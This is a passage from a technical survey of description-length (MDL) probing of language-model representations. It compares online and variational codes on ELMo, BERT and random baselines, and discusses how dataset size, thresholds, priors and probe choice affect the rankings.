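For entities and relations, layer 2 does slightly better than layer 1 on online codelength and accuracy, but layer 1 does better on variational codelength. The online codelengths differ by less than 300 bits out of 27,000 for entities (compressions of 19.9 and 19.8) and by only about 200 bits out of 8,800 for relations. Voita and Titov report one value for each case, without a range over random seeds, so we can't tell which layer is better on these tasks.

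The coreference result is more serious, because the variational code at layer 2 is shorter for the random copy than for the trained network. The bits used to encode the probe's weights explain only part of this, since the variational probe is also slightly more accurate on the random copy (90.5% versus 90.3% on the trained network). The ordinary probe is more accurate on the trained network (92.2% versus 90.4%).

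*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites Blier and Ollivier's results in favour of the online code, but the results on ELMo are mixed. At layer 1, the online code is shorter than the variational code on five of the seven tasks for the trained network, but longer on all seven for the random copy.

Alice could send whichever code is shorter, plus one bit to tell Bob which it is. Coreference at layer 2 would then take nearly the same number of bits with the random copy (54,300) as with the trained network (55,000). At layer 1, the trained network would still give a shorter code on every task. The random copy's code would be 8% longer for coreference and 54% longer for constituents (compared with 90% under the online code alone).

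So the online code exaggerates the gap between the trained network and its random copy. Part of the random copy's long online code evidently comes from how the ordinary probe trains. On constituents at layer 1, the variational probe reaches 81.4% accuracy with the random copy and the ordinary probe only 77.6%, but with the trained network they reach 86.0% and 86.4%. The ordinary probe uses dropout and stops early, while the variational probe has no dropout and trains for at least 200 epochs. Voita and Titov didn't test which of these differences matters.

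### Does codelength add anything to accuracy here?

Accuracy ranks trained ELMo above the random copy on every task at both layers, so codelength isn't needed to get the order right. Much of the reason the gap looks larger in bits is that accuracy counts correct answers instead of errors. For part of speech, the error rate is 2.2% with the trained network and 4.3% with the random copy, nearly twice as high, while the codelength is 53% longer. For semantic roles, the random copy gives 93% more errors and 72% more bits. The gap in bits is clearly larger than the gap in errors only for constituents and relations.

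The random copy doesn't need a much bigger probe either. After pruning, the variational probe for part of speech at layer 1 has hidden layers of 50 and 228 units with the random copy, and 42 and 172 with the trained network. For relations, the probe is slightly smaller with the random copy than with the trained network. By comparison, the random tags in the control task required about seven times as many weights as the real ones. The random copy's extra bits probably come mostly from labels that remain hard to predict, which accuracy already partly captures.

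The results are similar for untrained networks. Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues (*When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?*, 2020) applied the online code to versions of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, trained on between 1 million and 30 billion words, and to three versions whose weights were all random. Total codelength fell as the training text grew, with most of the drop before 100 million words. The probes' ordinary scores followed much the same curve.

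The model cost was generally lowest for the random networks. Zhang and colleagues explain that the probe could barely learn the tasks from them, even with the full training set. The model cost is the online codelength minus the final loss, so it is small when the loss hardly improves between the first probe and the last. A researcher who reported only the model cost would conclude that the untrained networks were the easiest to read.

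Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, argue that researchers should fix the test data instead of replacing accuracy. They removed the test questions that a probe could answer from memory and compared BERT with a copy whose weights were all random. With an MLP probe on the Penn Treebank, BERT tagged 84.3% of the remaining words correctly and the random copy tagged 48.8%. Their figures imply that the scores before filtering were about 97% and 83%.

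They describe the words their filter removes, 97% of the test set, as having only one tag in the training data. If that were right, guessing each word's most frequent tag would score around 97%, but Zhang and Bowman measured roughly 90%. The filter probably removes every combination of word and tag that occurred in training. The remaining words would then mostly be ones that memorisation can't get right, and that alone would lower a random network's accuracy. On relations, though, the filter removes only 3% of the questions, and BERT still scores 65.0% to the random copy's 26.0%, so accuracy separates the two networks there with little help from the filter.

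Ray Choudhury and Kalra also give a theoretical reason why codelength may be unnecessary. Under the classical (d/2) log₂ n formula, describing the probe should take the same number of bits for both networks. But the formula is far off for linear probes as well as large ones. For tagging with ELMo, it gives about 460,000 bits for a linear probe, several times the whole codelength that Voita and Titov measured. Ray Choudhury and Kalra limit their conclusion to the datasets they tested and say they don't mean it as a general criticism of MDL probes.

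Comparing a trained network with a random one is also an easy test. Researchers more often need to compare two trained networks. *The Rediscovery Hypothesis* (2021) measured online codelengths for constituents on many versions of CoVe, a network trained to translate, with different losses on its training task. Versions with lower losses had shorter codelengths overall, but those with losses from 1.9 to 2.5 had indistinguishable codelengths. F1 failed to separate versions over a narrower range of losses.

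## Does the ranking change with the amount of labelled data?

The ranking can change. In *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) used the same part-of-speech tagging task and probe as Voita and Titov. They found that ELMo's embedding layer (layer 0) gives the shortest code with 461 labelled words, but layer 1 gives the shortest code with 474,838. They object that a description length is specific to one dataset size, and propose two scores that stay the same as the dataset grows.

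### Two experiments where the order changed

Whitney and colleagues measure codelengths in nats, the unit that comes from using natural logarithms (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). The loss in this table is that of a probe trained on all the labels available:

| | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codelength with 461 labels (nats) | 885 | 1,009 | 1,018 |
| Loss with 461 labels (nats per label) | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
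| Codelength with 474,838 labels (nats) | 92,403 | 52,649 | 65,469 |
| Loss with 474,838 labels (nats per label) | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

A likely reason is that a common word like "the" always has the same vector at layer 0, so a probe needs very few examples to learn its tag. At layers 1 and 2, the vector also varies with context, and the probe needs more examples before that context helps more than it hinders. Whitney and colleagues didn't test this explanation. They averaged over four random subsamples of the data at each size, but the table doesn't show how much the results varied between subsamples, so it's hard to say how reliable the 124-nat gap between layers 0 and 1 is.

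ELMo's layers rank in the same order with 474,838 labels as Voita and Titov found with 950,028, so their ranking doesn't depend on having the full corpus.

The second experiment represents handwritten digits from MNIST in three ways: as raw pixels, as the last hidden layer of a network trained to recognise the photographs in CIFAR-10, and as eight numbers from a variational autoencoder. The autoencoder is a network that learns to compress each image into those numbers and rebuild the image from them.

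| | CIFAR features | Pixels | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codelength with 60 labels (nats) | 123 | 147 | 94 |
| Loss with 60 labels (nats per label) | 0.88 | 1.54 | 0.70 |
| Codelength with 31,936 labels (nats) | 2,165 | 5,002 | 4,898 |
| Loss with 31,936 labels (nats per label) | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.13 |

The autoencoder has the shortest code with 60 labels, but the CIFAR features have the shortest with 31,936. The uniform code takes 138 nats for 60 labels, so Alice would do better to send them without a probe than with one trained on pixels.

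As the amount of data grows, the ranking by codelength changes later than the ranking by loss. With 31,936 labels, the probe on pixels already predicts better than the probe on the autoencoder's numbers, but its code is still longer because the total includes its bad early predictions. Whitney and colleagues write that the best representation changes with dataset size on both tasks, whether measured by loss or by codelength. On ELMo, though, layer 1 has the lowest loss at both sizes (by only 0.01 at the smaller one), and only the layer with the shortest codelength changes.

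### Why more data can change the order

Whitney and colleagues use the loss-data curve to compare the scores that researchers give to representations. Write L(n) for its height at n labels. Accuracy, or the loss on a test set, takes a single point on the curve, at whatever n the researcher happens to have. Mutual information takes the limit of the curve for infinite data and an ideal probe. Description length, as before, is the area under the curve up to n:

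L(1) + L(2) + … + L(n)

If one representation's loss curve lies below another's everywhere, their ranking does not depend on the dataset size. If the curves cross, both the loss at a single dataset size and the area under the curve can favour one representation before the crossing and the other some way after it.

The area also never stops growing unless the labels are fully predictable. Even a perfect probe needs H(y|x) per label on average, so n labels take at least n × H(y|x). On top of this comes the cost of learning:

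codelength ≈ n × (loss of the best probe) + learning cost

The learning cost usually grows more slowly than the number of labels, n, so the learning cost per label shrinks towards zero and the codelength per label approaches the loss of the best probe. Donoway and colleagues cite a standard result that the learning cost grows at most like the square root of n for convex losses, but they don't claim any particular rate for neural networks.

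This matters because the learning cost is what distinguishes description length from accuracy. In the worked example, the final probes for representations A and B both had a loss of 0.25 bits per label, and the codelengths for 1,000 labels were 560 and 820 bits. If we add another 9,000 labels and the loss stays at 0.25, both codes grow by 2,250 bits, to 2,810 and 3,070. The gap is still 260 bits, but B's code is now 9% longer than A's instead of 46%.

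### A noisy copy against the raw bits

Whitney and colleagues constructed an example in which the order has to change. Each input x is a string of d random bits. A secret list s picks out some of the positions, and the label y is 1 if an odd number of the picked bits are 1. This is called a parity. There are two representations of the input:

- The noisy copy is a single bit that equals the label, except that it is flipped with probability α.
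- The raw representation is x itself.

With the noisy copy, a probe can repeat the bit it receives, which is right with probability 1 − α from the start, and it can never do better. With the raw bits, a learner that knows the label is a parity can find s by Gaussian elimination, using one linear equation per labelled example. It needs d independent equations, and n random examples very probably contain them once n is a little larger than d. The learner mostly guesses until it has these equations, and then makes no mistakes.

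Take d = 1,000 and α = 0.1. Each label then takes about 0.47 bits with the noisy copy. With the raw bits, Alice sends 1 bit for each label that gives Bob a new equation and nothing for the others, because Bob can work them out:

| Labels | Noisy copy (bits) | Raw bits (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 235 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 469 | about 1,000 |
| 2,130 | about 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 4,690 | 1,000 |

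The raw bits overtake the noisy copy in accuracy at around 1,000 labels, but their codelength doesn't become shorter until around 2,130. With α = 0.01, the noisy copy would have the shorter codelength until about 12,400 labels, long after the probe on the raw bits had become perfect.

The pattern in Whitney and colleagues' example, which they call concocted, is general. Marty and colleagues write the codelength of any solution as a fixed length for describing the model plus a constant length per label, so it grows along a straight line as labels are added. The line for a simple but inaccurate solution starts low but rises steeply, so a more complex and accurate solution eventually has the shorter codelength. They tested this on coloured digits, where a network could use either a simple or a complex feature to predict the label. Across their settings, the dataset size at which the two lines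 crossed correlated at 0.976 with the size at which trained networks switched features.

### Why not use mutual information?

Mutual information doesn't depend on n, so it might look like the obvious way out. But no processing of an input can add information about the label. For any function φ,

I(y; φ(x)) ≤ I(y; x)

If we rank representations by mutual information, the raw text always comes first or ties for first, however the other representations were trained, because of the data-processing inequality.

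Trained and untrained versions of networks like BERT tie on how much information their vectors have about the tags. Pimentel and colleagues make the mild assumption that BERT never gives the same vector to two words in different sentences or positions, since there are far more possible vectors than sentences. Someone with unlimited computing power could then recover the whole sentence from the vectors, so the vectors have exactly as much information about the tags as the sentence does. The same is true of an untrained network if its vectors are distinct too. Whitney and colleagues compare this to an intercepted message in code, which has high mutual information with the enemy's plan even if nobody can decrypt it.

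Estimates of mutual information differ between representations only because researchers compute them from probes trained on limited data. For Turkish, Pimentel and colleagues had about 38,000 training words. Their probe on BERT left 0.36 bits of uncertainty about each tag, while their probe on fastText, which ignores context, left 0.23. If BERT's vector determines the word, the true uncertainty can't be higher for BERT than for fastText. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the finite training set, so estimates of mutual information also depend on the amount of labelled data.

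### Scores with a fixed target

Whitney and colleagues instead ask how much it takes to learn a probe that is good enough. The researcher chooses a loss ε that counts as solving the task. Surplus description length (SDL) is the area between the loss-data curve and a horizontal line at ε, and ε sample complexity (εSC) is the number of labels at which the curve reaches that line:

SDL(ε) = Σᵢ max(0, L(i) − ε), for i = 1, 2, 3, …

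εSC(ε) = the smallest n for which L(n) ≤ ε

Although the sum in the first formula has no upper limit, if the loss never rises with more data, every term after the curve reaches ε is zero, so labels added after that point don't change the sum. With ε = 0.3 bits, representation A in the worked example has an SDL of 170 + 50 + 40 = 260 bits, and B has 170 + 130 + 160 + 60 = 520. A reaches the target with 400 labels and B with 1,000, the next size measured, so another 9,000 labels wouldn't change any of these numbers.

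An earlier formula in the paper subtracts H(y|x), the entropy of the label given the original input, instead of ε. Nobody can compute this entropy for real text. The sum would also be infinite for a representation that has lost any information about the label, because its loss could never fall to H(y|x).

Whitney and colleagues used ε = 0.1 nats per label in both experiments. These are the results at the larger dataset sizes:

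| Representation | SDL (nats) | εSC (labels) |
|---|---|---|
| ELMo, layer 0 | more than 40,883 | more than 474,838 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 2,765 | 237,967 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 7,070 | 474,838 |
| MNIST, CIFAR features | 261 | 3,395 |
| MNIST, pixels | 1,837 | 31,936 |
| MNIST, autoencoder | more than 1,705 | more than 31,936 |

When a probe's loss is still above ε after training on all the available labels, the measured area is only part of the total, so Whitney and colleagues report it as a lower bound. All three ELMo layers get lower bounds with 461 labels (more than 479, 529 and 562 nats), and all three MNIST representations do with 60 labels. A researcher can see from these results that there isn't enough data to choose a representation, whereas codelength would have given a ranking anyway.

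Lower bounds can also leave a comparison undecided at larger dataset sizes. The autoencoder's bound is 132 nats below the SDL of the pixels. If its loss stayed at 0.13, about 4,400 more labels would raise the bound above the pixels' SDL, but the dataset doesn't have that many more.

However, the SDL values for ELMo don't fit the definition, so they are less believable than the order of the layers. Subtracting 0.1 nats per label from the codelength should never give more than the SDL, because the SDL is the same sum without its negative terms. For layer 1 the subtraction gives 52,649 − 47,484 = 5,165 nats, nearly twice the SDL in the table, and for layer 2 it gives 17,985. The MNIST values pass the same check. Perhaps the ELMo codelengths and SDLs come from different sets of dataset sizes, since Whitney and colleagues measured extra points near the threshold to locate εSC.

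The algorithm in the paper's appendix, which comes with a proof, also has a stricter rule for when an estimate is final. It requires the measured loss to fall to ε/2, while in the experiments a loss below ε was enough. Layers 1 and 2 of ELMo, which had losses of 0.08 and 0.09, would have only lower bounds under the stricter rule.

### What does the threshold cost?

The researcher's choice of ε can reverse the ranking, just as n can. If ε is 0.76 nats, which layers 0 and 1 of ELMo both reach with 461 labels, their codelengths imply an SDL of about 534 nats for layer 0 and 659 for layer 1, so layer 0 ranks higher. At 0.1 nats, layer 1 ranks higher by a wide margin. In the parity example, the noisy copy is the best possible representation for any ε above 0.47 bits but never solves the task for any ε below that.

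Researchers can debate which threshold is appropriate, while n is often just the size of an existing annotated corpus. Engineers can base the threshold on what their application requires. Whitney and colleagues give the example of an object detector that only needs to be right on 80% of video frames, and εSC also works with accuracy in place of the loss. For research, they suggest training a large model on the raw data and using its validation loss as ε. This guarantees that the target is attainable, but the loss depends on how much data the model had. The threshold is therefore independent of dataset size only if researchers agree on one value and keep it.

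Donoway and colleagues avoid the threshold by subtracting the final model's loss on new examples. They point out that SDL needs effectively unlimited data and, in its original form, requires knowing the best achievable loss, which is rarely known. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) uses a similar quantity, the area between the loss curve and the final loss, as a rough measure of how much structure a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. Without a fixed target loss, however, the results again depend on dataset size.

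Dividing by n doesn't solve this. Donoway and colleagues describe a task made up of separate facts, where a model learns each fact from its first example. If there are 1,000 facts, and knowing one saves 2 bits on every later example of it, their formula gives an excess description length per example of about 0.09 bits with 100 examples, 0.60 with 1,790 and 0.20 with 10,000. The value per example rises and then falls, even though the task stays the same and the total keeps rising towards 2,000 bits.

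SDL and εSC also depend on the probe and how it is trained, as Whitney and colleagues acknowledge. In the parity example, the raw bits rank higher only because the learner solves equations. An ordinary MLP trained by gradient descent would probably never learn a long parity, so the noisy copy would rank higher at every dataset size.

### When is a fixed dataset the right one?

One reply is that description length was never meant to be independent of n. Alice has a particular set of labels to send, and the codelength is the number of bits she needs to send them. Whitney and colleagues partly agree, accepting that if only a fixed set of data will ever be available, a score at that size might be a reasonable choice. They are concerned about people who pick a representation using one dataset and then build a system with more or fewer labels.

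This concern applies to probing even though part-of-speech probes are rarely deployed, because researchers usually generalize beyond one corpus. They conclude that layer 1 of ELMo represents parts of speech better than layer 0, but with 461 labels the same method supports the opposite conclusion. The reply works for a claim about the labels in hand, but a general claim about the network needs a ranking that holds over a range of dataset sizes.

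With the online code, checking whether the ranking changes takes no extra training, because the running total after each block is the codelength for the labels sent so far. In the worked example, the totals are 200, 280, 380 and 560 bits for A, and 200, 360, 580 and 820 bits for B. A's total is lower from the second block onwards.

We can't use total codelength, compression or codelength per label to compare datasets of different sizes. On the same task and ELMo layer, going from 461 to 474,838 labels raises compression from about 1.7 to about 34 and lowers the codelength from 2.2 to 0.11 nats per label. Voita and Titov's online compression at layer 1 is 58.8 for part of speech and about 3.3 for relations, but part of speech has 300 times as many training examples, so we can't tell from these two numbers how much harder relations are to extract.

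Comparisons between languages have the same problem. The training sets that Pimentel and colleagues used range from about 3,000 words in Marathi to nearly 1.2 million in Czech, so we should expect higher compression for Czech even if BERT represented both languages equally well. Cutting every dataset to the same number of labels removes this problem, as long as the block boundaries also fall at the same numbers of labels. Even then, the tasks may differ in how many classes they have and how predictable the labels are without any representation, so description length is still best suited to comparing two representations of the same examples.

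## How much does the result depend on the probe and the prior?

A codelength depends on the probe, how the researcher trains it and, with the variational code, the prior. Voita and Titov write that the probe's settings don't affect the conclusions, so researchers don't have to search for good ones, and Voita repeats this in her blog post. ELMo's layers have the same order by codelength for the real tags with all ten probes they tried, but those probes differ only in depth and width. Voita and Titov didn't vary the optimiser, the learning rate or the prior, each of which can also change a codelength.

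### A prior can favour one probe over another

With the variational code, the number of bits Alice needs for the probe depends on how probable she and Bob considered its weights before she saw any labels. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) call this a fundamental problem in *Pareto Probing*, because the results will always depend on the choice of prior. Even with linear probes, a researcher can "hack" the prior to favour some probes over others.

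Suppose there are only two possible probes. Probe A predicts the labels well from one representation, and probe B predicts them equally well from another. If each probe has a prior probability of 1/2, naming either takes 1 bit, and the two representations have the same total code length. If the prior gives probe B a probability of only 1/1,024, naming it takes 10 bits and naming probe A takes almost none. Changing only the prior has made the total code length about 10 bits shorter for the first representation than for the second.

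With 2 million weights, the choice of prior can affect the result far more. At the extreme, Alice could train a probe first and then propose a prior concentrated on the weights she found. Sending the probe would then take almost no bits, because the prior would already contain what she learned from the labels. She and Bob rule this out by agreeing on the prior before anyone looks at the labels, but the prior they choose can still happen to suit one representation better than another.

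### Halving a representation

The size of the numbers in a representation is enough to cause this. If we divide every number by two, the vectors contain the same information, and a probe with weights twice as large makes the same predictions. But under an N(0,1) prior, larger weights usually take more bits. The table follows one weight as the representation grows or shrinks:

| Representation multiplied by | Mean of the weight | Standard deviation | Cost under N(0,1) |
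|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.025 | 4.8 bits |
| 2 | 1 | 0.05 | 4.3 bits |
| 1 | 2 | 0.1 | 5.5 bits |
| 1/2 | 4 | 0.2 | 13.2 bits |
| 1/4 | 8 | 0.4 | 46.9 bits |

The probe makes the same predictions in every row. Halving the values in the representation adds 7.7 bits for this weight, so a probe with a thousand such weights would need 7,700 more bits. The real increase may be smaller, because Alice could settle for smaller weights and slightly worse predictions.

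One simple fix is to standardise the representation, so that each of its numbers has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the dataset. This takes no bits, because Bob has the representations and can standardise them himself. Another is for Alice and Bob to agree on a list of, say, 21 priors with different widths, and for Alice to pick one after training. Telling Bob her choice takes log₂ 21, or about 4.4 bits, for the entire probe.

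### Which prior did Voita and Titov use?

Voita and Titov took their layers from Louizos and colleagues, who offer a log-uniform prior and a half-Cauchy prior for the scale that each neuron's weights share. Voita and Titov don't say which they used, but it was probably the log-uniform prior. They compare their method to variational dropout, an earlier technique that uses this prior, and a published implementation of the layers, *BayesianLayers.py* (Ullrich and Louizos, 2017), includes only the log-uniform version.

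If so, their codelengths don't have the problem in the table. Under the log-uniform prior, the bits for a scale depend only on its variance divided by its squared mean. If every number in the representation is halved, Alice can double the mean and standard deviation of each input's scale. This leaves the ratio and the other weights unchanged, so the shortest possible codelength stays the same. This also works if each of ELMo's 1,024 numbers shrinks or grows by a different factor.

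Training may still miss that shortest codelength. The published layers start every scale close to 1, and with Voita and Titov's learning rate, the optimiser changes a parameter by roughly 0.001 per step. If the representation were 100 times smaller, a scale would need about 99,000 steps to grow from 1 to 100 and compensate, unless the other weights grew instead.

Other harmless changes to a representation do affect the codelength. In the published layers, each bias (a constant that the probe adds to a unit's input) has an N(0,1) prior. If one input is always 3 higher than before and its weight is 2, the bias has to be 6 lower to compensate, and moving it from 0 to −6 adds 26 bits. Standardising the inputs prevents this, but rotating the vectors can still change the codelength. Suppose one number in each vector determines the label, so the probe can switch off the other 1,023 inputs. If we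 rotate the vectors so that this information is spread evenly over all 1,024 numbers, a linear probe can predict the label just as well but can't switch off any inputs. The prior therefore favours representations in which a few numbers determine the label.

### An arbitrary constant

*Fast Conditional Network Compression Using Bayesian HyperNetworks* (2022) recommends the log-uniform prior because it allows both very small and very large scales. The same property makes the prior improper, so its codelengths contain an arbitrary constant. If we write its density as C/|z|, halving C adds one bit for every scale in the probe.

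Voita and Titov's probe for ELMo has 3,024 scales, one for each of its 1,024 inputs and 2,000 hidden units. Halving C would add one bit per scale, so the codelength would grow by 3,024 bits at every ELMo layer and the differences between layers would stay the same. But a probe with two hidden layers of 50 units has 1,124 scales, so its codelength would grow by only 1,124 bits. Comparisons between probes of different sizes therefore depend on C.

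Comparisons between the variational and online codes also depend on the value of C. For the real tags at layer 1, the variational code takes 85,000 bits and the online code takes 96,000. A value of C about 12 times smaller would add 3.6 bits per scale to the variational code and close the gap. We therefore can't conclude from these totals that the variational code is more efficient on ELMo.

The half-Cauchy prior is a proper distribution, so it has no such constant. Doubling a scale adds at most about one bit to the codelength, so the prior comes close to treating all scales equally, which no proper prior can do exactly. Louizos and colleagues' version also has one scale that the whole layer shares. Adjusting it can compensate for a change in the size of the entire representation, which adds about one bit in total. The researcher has to choose a typical size for that shared scale.

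### Does the online code avoid the problem?

The online code doesn't need a prior over weights. In a footnote, Pimentel and colleagues accept that it can compare probes of any kind, because it uses only their output probabilities and not their parameters.

The training procedure acts much like a prior. The initial weights, optimiser, learning rate and stopping rule all influence which solution a probe reaches from a small number of labels. Li, Bornschein and Hutter (2023) note in *Evaluating Representations with Readout Model Switching* that the codelength depends heavily on the training algorithm.

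The scale of the numbers in the representation can also affect the codelength. If a researcher halves every number and changes nothing else, the probe starts with the same weights but smaller inputs, so it makes different predictions at first and follows a different path through training. With enough labels and training time it may end up equally good, but the codelength includes the predictions it made along the way. Voita and Titov's ten probes don't measure this effect, because they all use the same vectors and optimiser.

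### Keeping accuracy and complexity apart

Pimentel and colleagues suggest keeping accuracy and complexity separate instead of adding them together. They train many probes on each representation and plot each probe's accuracy against its complexity. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. For example, if one probe reaches 80% accuracy at complexity 2 and another reaches 90% at complexity 5, both are Pareto optimal, but a probe that reaches 88% at complexity 6 is not. The Pareto-optimal probes form a frontier, and the researcher compares the frontiers of different representations.

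They first measured complexity by the rank and the nuclear norm of a linear probe's weight matrix. The rank is how many independent directions of the representation the probe uses. The nuclear norm is the sum of the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches its input in each direction. For each representation, task and language, they trained 50 probes with a limit on the rank and 50 with a penalty on the nuclear norm.

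The one-hot representation, a vector with a 1 in the position assigned to the word and 0 everywhere else, is best when only simplicity counts. On part-of-speech tagging in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, one-hot and fastText vectors gave higher accuracy than BERT at every level of the nuclear norm. In English, one-hot vectors were best for simple probes, and ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, was best for complex ones. Pimentel and colleagues explain that the word's identity is the most important clue for this task, and that one-hot vectors make it as easy to use as possible.

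The comparison is generous to one-hot vectors, though. Pimentel and colleagues trained the one-hot representation's word vectors together with the probe but kept all the other vectors fixed. The penalty applies only to the probe's matrix, so it leaves out what the word vectors learn. Training could even enlarge the vectors and shrink the matrix, which would reduce the nuclear norm without changing any prediction. The matrix's rank doesn't depend on its scale, and the experiments showed similar trends with rank, but rank also leaves out the word vectors. The online codelength would include what these vectors learn, because Alice would have to send the labels from which Bob learns them.

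The one-hot result is an argument against choosing a representation by simplicity alone. Description length also accounts for how well the probe predicts, because the labels take more bits to encode when a simple probe predicts them badly. But it fixes the trade-off between the two by counting a bit for the probe the same as a bit for the labels. A frontier doesn't fix this trade-off, so it can show that one representation is better for simple probes and another for complex ones. However, two frontiers that cross don't give an overall ranking.

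Pimentel and colleagues summarize the frontier with a single number, the Pareto hypervolume, which is roughly the area under it. Calculating this number requires an upper limit on complexity, and they recommend showing the curves too.

### A measure of complexity without a prior

Pimentel and colleagues also measured complexity without assuming a prior or a family of probes. For each representation, they trained 50 probes with up to five hidden layers. They trained each probe a second time on shuffled labels and recorded its accuracy on that training data to measure how much the probe could memorise. Unlike Hewitt and Liang's control task, shuffling gives every occurrence of a word its own random label.

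On part-of-speech tagging and on labelling the grammatical relation between two words, probes that memorised little were about as accurate as probes that memorised a lot. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that these tasks are too easy, since looking up words in the training data already gives 86% accuracy on English tags. They recommend dependency parsing, where the probe has to find which word each word in the sentence attaches to. The hypervolumes for parsing were:

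| Language | One-hot | Random vector for each word | fastText | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| English | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Finnish | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| Marathi | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Turkish | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.39 |

BERT now leads clearly in Basque, English and Finnish and by less in Turkish, but fastText is still slightly ahead in Marathi. One-hot vectors come last in every language. The choice of task therefore matters here at least as much as the choice of complexity measure.

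### Choosing a probe for each representation

Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, argue that using the same probe for every representation is unfair, since a representation may do badly only because the probe doesn't suit it. For each representation, they choose the probe with the highest Bayesian evidence. This probe also has the shortest Bayesian codelength, which is the negative logarithm of the evidence.

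The candidates are a linear probe and MLPs with one or two hidden layers of 100 units. For each, the method also fits the strength of the weight decay, which is equivalent to fitting the width of a normal prior. This solves the scale problem. If Alice could fit the prior's width, the weight would take 4.3 bits in every row of the table above.

Alice fits the prior after seeing the labels, so a complete message to Bob would also have to include her choices. Naming one of three architectures takes 1.6 bits. The largest probe has six weight decay strengths, one for the weights and one for the biases of each layer, and at ten bits each they would add 60 bits. This is a small addition for a large dataset. But in one analysis, Immer and colleagues fitted a separate strength for every weight of a linear probe, and sending those strengths could take many more bits.

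They tested the method on 28 tasks. Most concern the part of speech, tense, number or case of a word in six languages, and the others concern the relation between two words or the meaning of whole sentences. The main results were:

- **Random vectors** never had higher evidence than trained representations.
- **fastText** did better than multilingual BERT on tense, and on every word-level task in Turkish.
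- **BERT** did better on case in every language except Turkish, and on the relation between two words in all languages.
- **Linear probes** were rarely the best choice for tasks about words and their relations, except with random vectors.

Immer and colleagues think fastText does well in Turkish because it builds a word's vector from pieces of its spelling, and Turkish expresses much of its grammar by adding endings to words.

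Random vectors were an easy test of the method. Immer and colleagues drew a new vector for every example, so the vectors contained no information about the word. A probe could do no better than predict the most common label, which explains why the method always chose a linear probe. Zhang and Bowman's untrained LSTMs are a much harder test because their vectors do contain information about the words, but Immer and colleagues didn't include such a network.

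Their figures are also estimates, and Alice might not be able to achieve codelengths that short. Nobody can compute the evidence of a neural probe exactly, so they use the Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior with a normal distribution centred on the trained weights. Unlike the variational codelength, a Laplace estimate can be shorter than the Bayesian codelength.

### Switching probes as labels arrive

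The best probe also depends on how many labels Bob has. Small probes tend to predict better at first, and large ones may overtake them later. Blier and Ollivier dealt with this on images by letting Alice choose the amount of training for each block. Li and colleagues let her and Bob switch between whole probes. In the following example, two probes encode 1,000 labels:

| Labels | Small probe | Large probe |
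|---|---|---|
| First 200 | 0.9 bits each | 1.8 bits each |
| Other 800 | 0.6 bits each | 0.4 bits each |
| Total | 660 bits | 680 bits |

Using the small probe for the first 200 labels and the large one for the rest would take 180 + 320 = 500 bits. An ordinary Bayesian mixture of the two needs about 661 bits, because it weights each probe by its predictions on all the labels so far, and the large probe never makes up for its poor early predictions. Statisticians call this the catch-up phenomenon.

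In Li and colleagues' method, Alice and Bob train all the probes side by side. They encode each label with a weighted average of the probes' predictions, then use the label to update both the weights and the probes. They also assume that the best probe may change at each step, with a small probability that shrinks as more labels arrive. This lets the weight shift to the large probe soon after it starts predicting better. If they tune the method for one switch, it adds at most about 15 bits to the 500 in the example.

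Using more probes also adds little to the codelength. With ten probes and the 950,000 labels of the Penn Treebank, the same setting gives a total at most about 21 bits longer than that of the best single probe. A researcher can therefore include linear probes, large MLPs and several learning rates without guessing which will suit each representation. However, training all ten probes takes more computation than training one.

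Li and colleagues prove that the expected number of extra bits, compared with the sequence of probes and weights that would have been best in hindsight, grows only logarithmically with the number of labels. The proof assumes simple statistical models fitted by maximum likelihood, and they acknowledge that neural networks trained by gradient descent don't meet these conditions. They applied the method to networks that process images and found that accuracy gave inconsistent comparisons when they used more than one kind of probe.

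### Can a prior be less arbitrary?

Shaw and colleagues look for a code that doesn't rely on an arbitrary prior. They define a universal two-part code as one whose shortest message for any data is at most a constant number of bits longer than that of any other two-part code. The constant may depend on the two codes but not on the data. Such codes exist in theory, but they need a class of models that can compute any computable function, and a prior under which describing a function takes about as many bits as the shortest program that computes it.

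No finite network meets the first condition, but Shaw and colleagues prove that transformers can approach it as they get more layers and longer inputs. They also construct a prior that researchers can use in ordinary training, a mixture of normal distributions that adapts to the weights.

The guarantee is limited for probing because a small MLP can't compute every function, whatever its prior, and because the theorem doesn't give the size of the constant. ELMo's layers 1 and 2 are 18,000 bits apart under the variational code, so two universal codes with constants larger than that could rank them differently. Shaw and colleagues didn't test the adaptive prior on probes.

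## Do models rely on the features that are easiest to extract?

Models often rely on the features that are easiest to extract when researchers fine-tune them, which means training the whole network further on a new task. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, fine-tuned language models on data where two features could both predict the labels. The models needed less evidence to rely on the correct feature when it was easier to extract relative to the misleading one. This correlation concerns what a model learns during further training, so a short codelength doesn't show that a network already uses a property in its predictions.

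### Information that the network may not use

A probe is a separate classifier, and the network's later layers don't necessarily use the information the probe uses. For example, ELMo's first layer could make nouns easy to tell from verbs even if ELMo's predictions never depended on the difference.

A direct way to test whether a model relies on a property is to remove the information about it. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* describes how Elazar and colleagues did this in 2021. They used a linear probe to find the directions that encode a property, deleted those directions from the vectors, and measured how much the model's performance changed. According to Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) in *Decodability is Not Causality*, the outcome was that a probe's performance need not correlate with how important the property is for the task.

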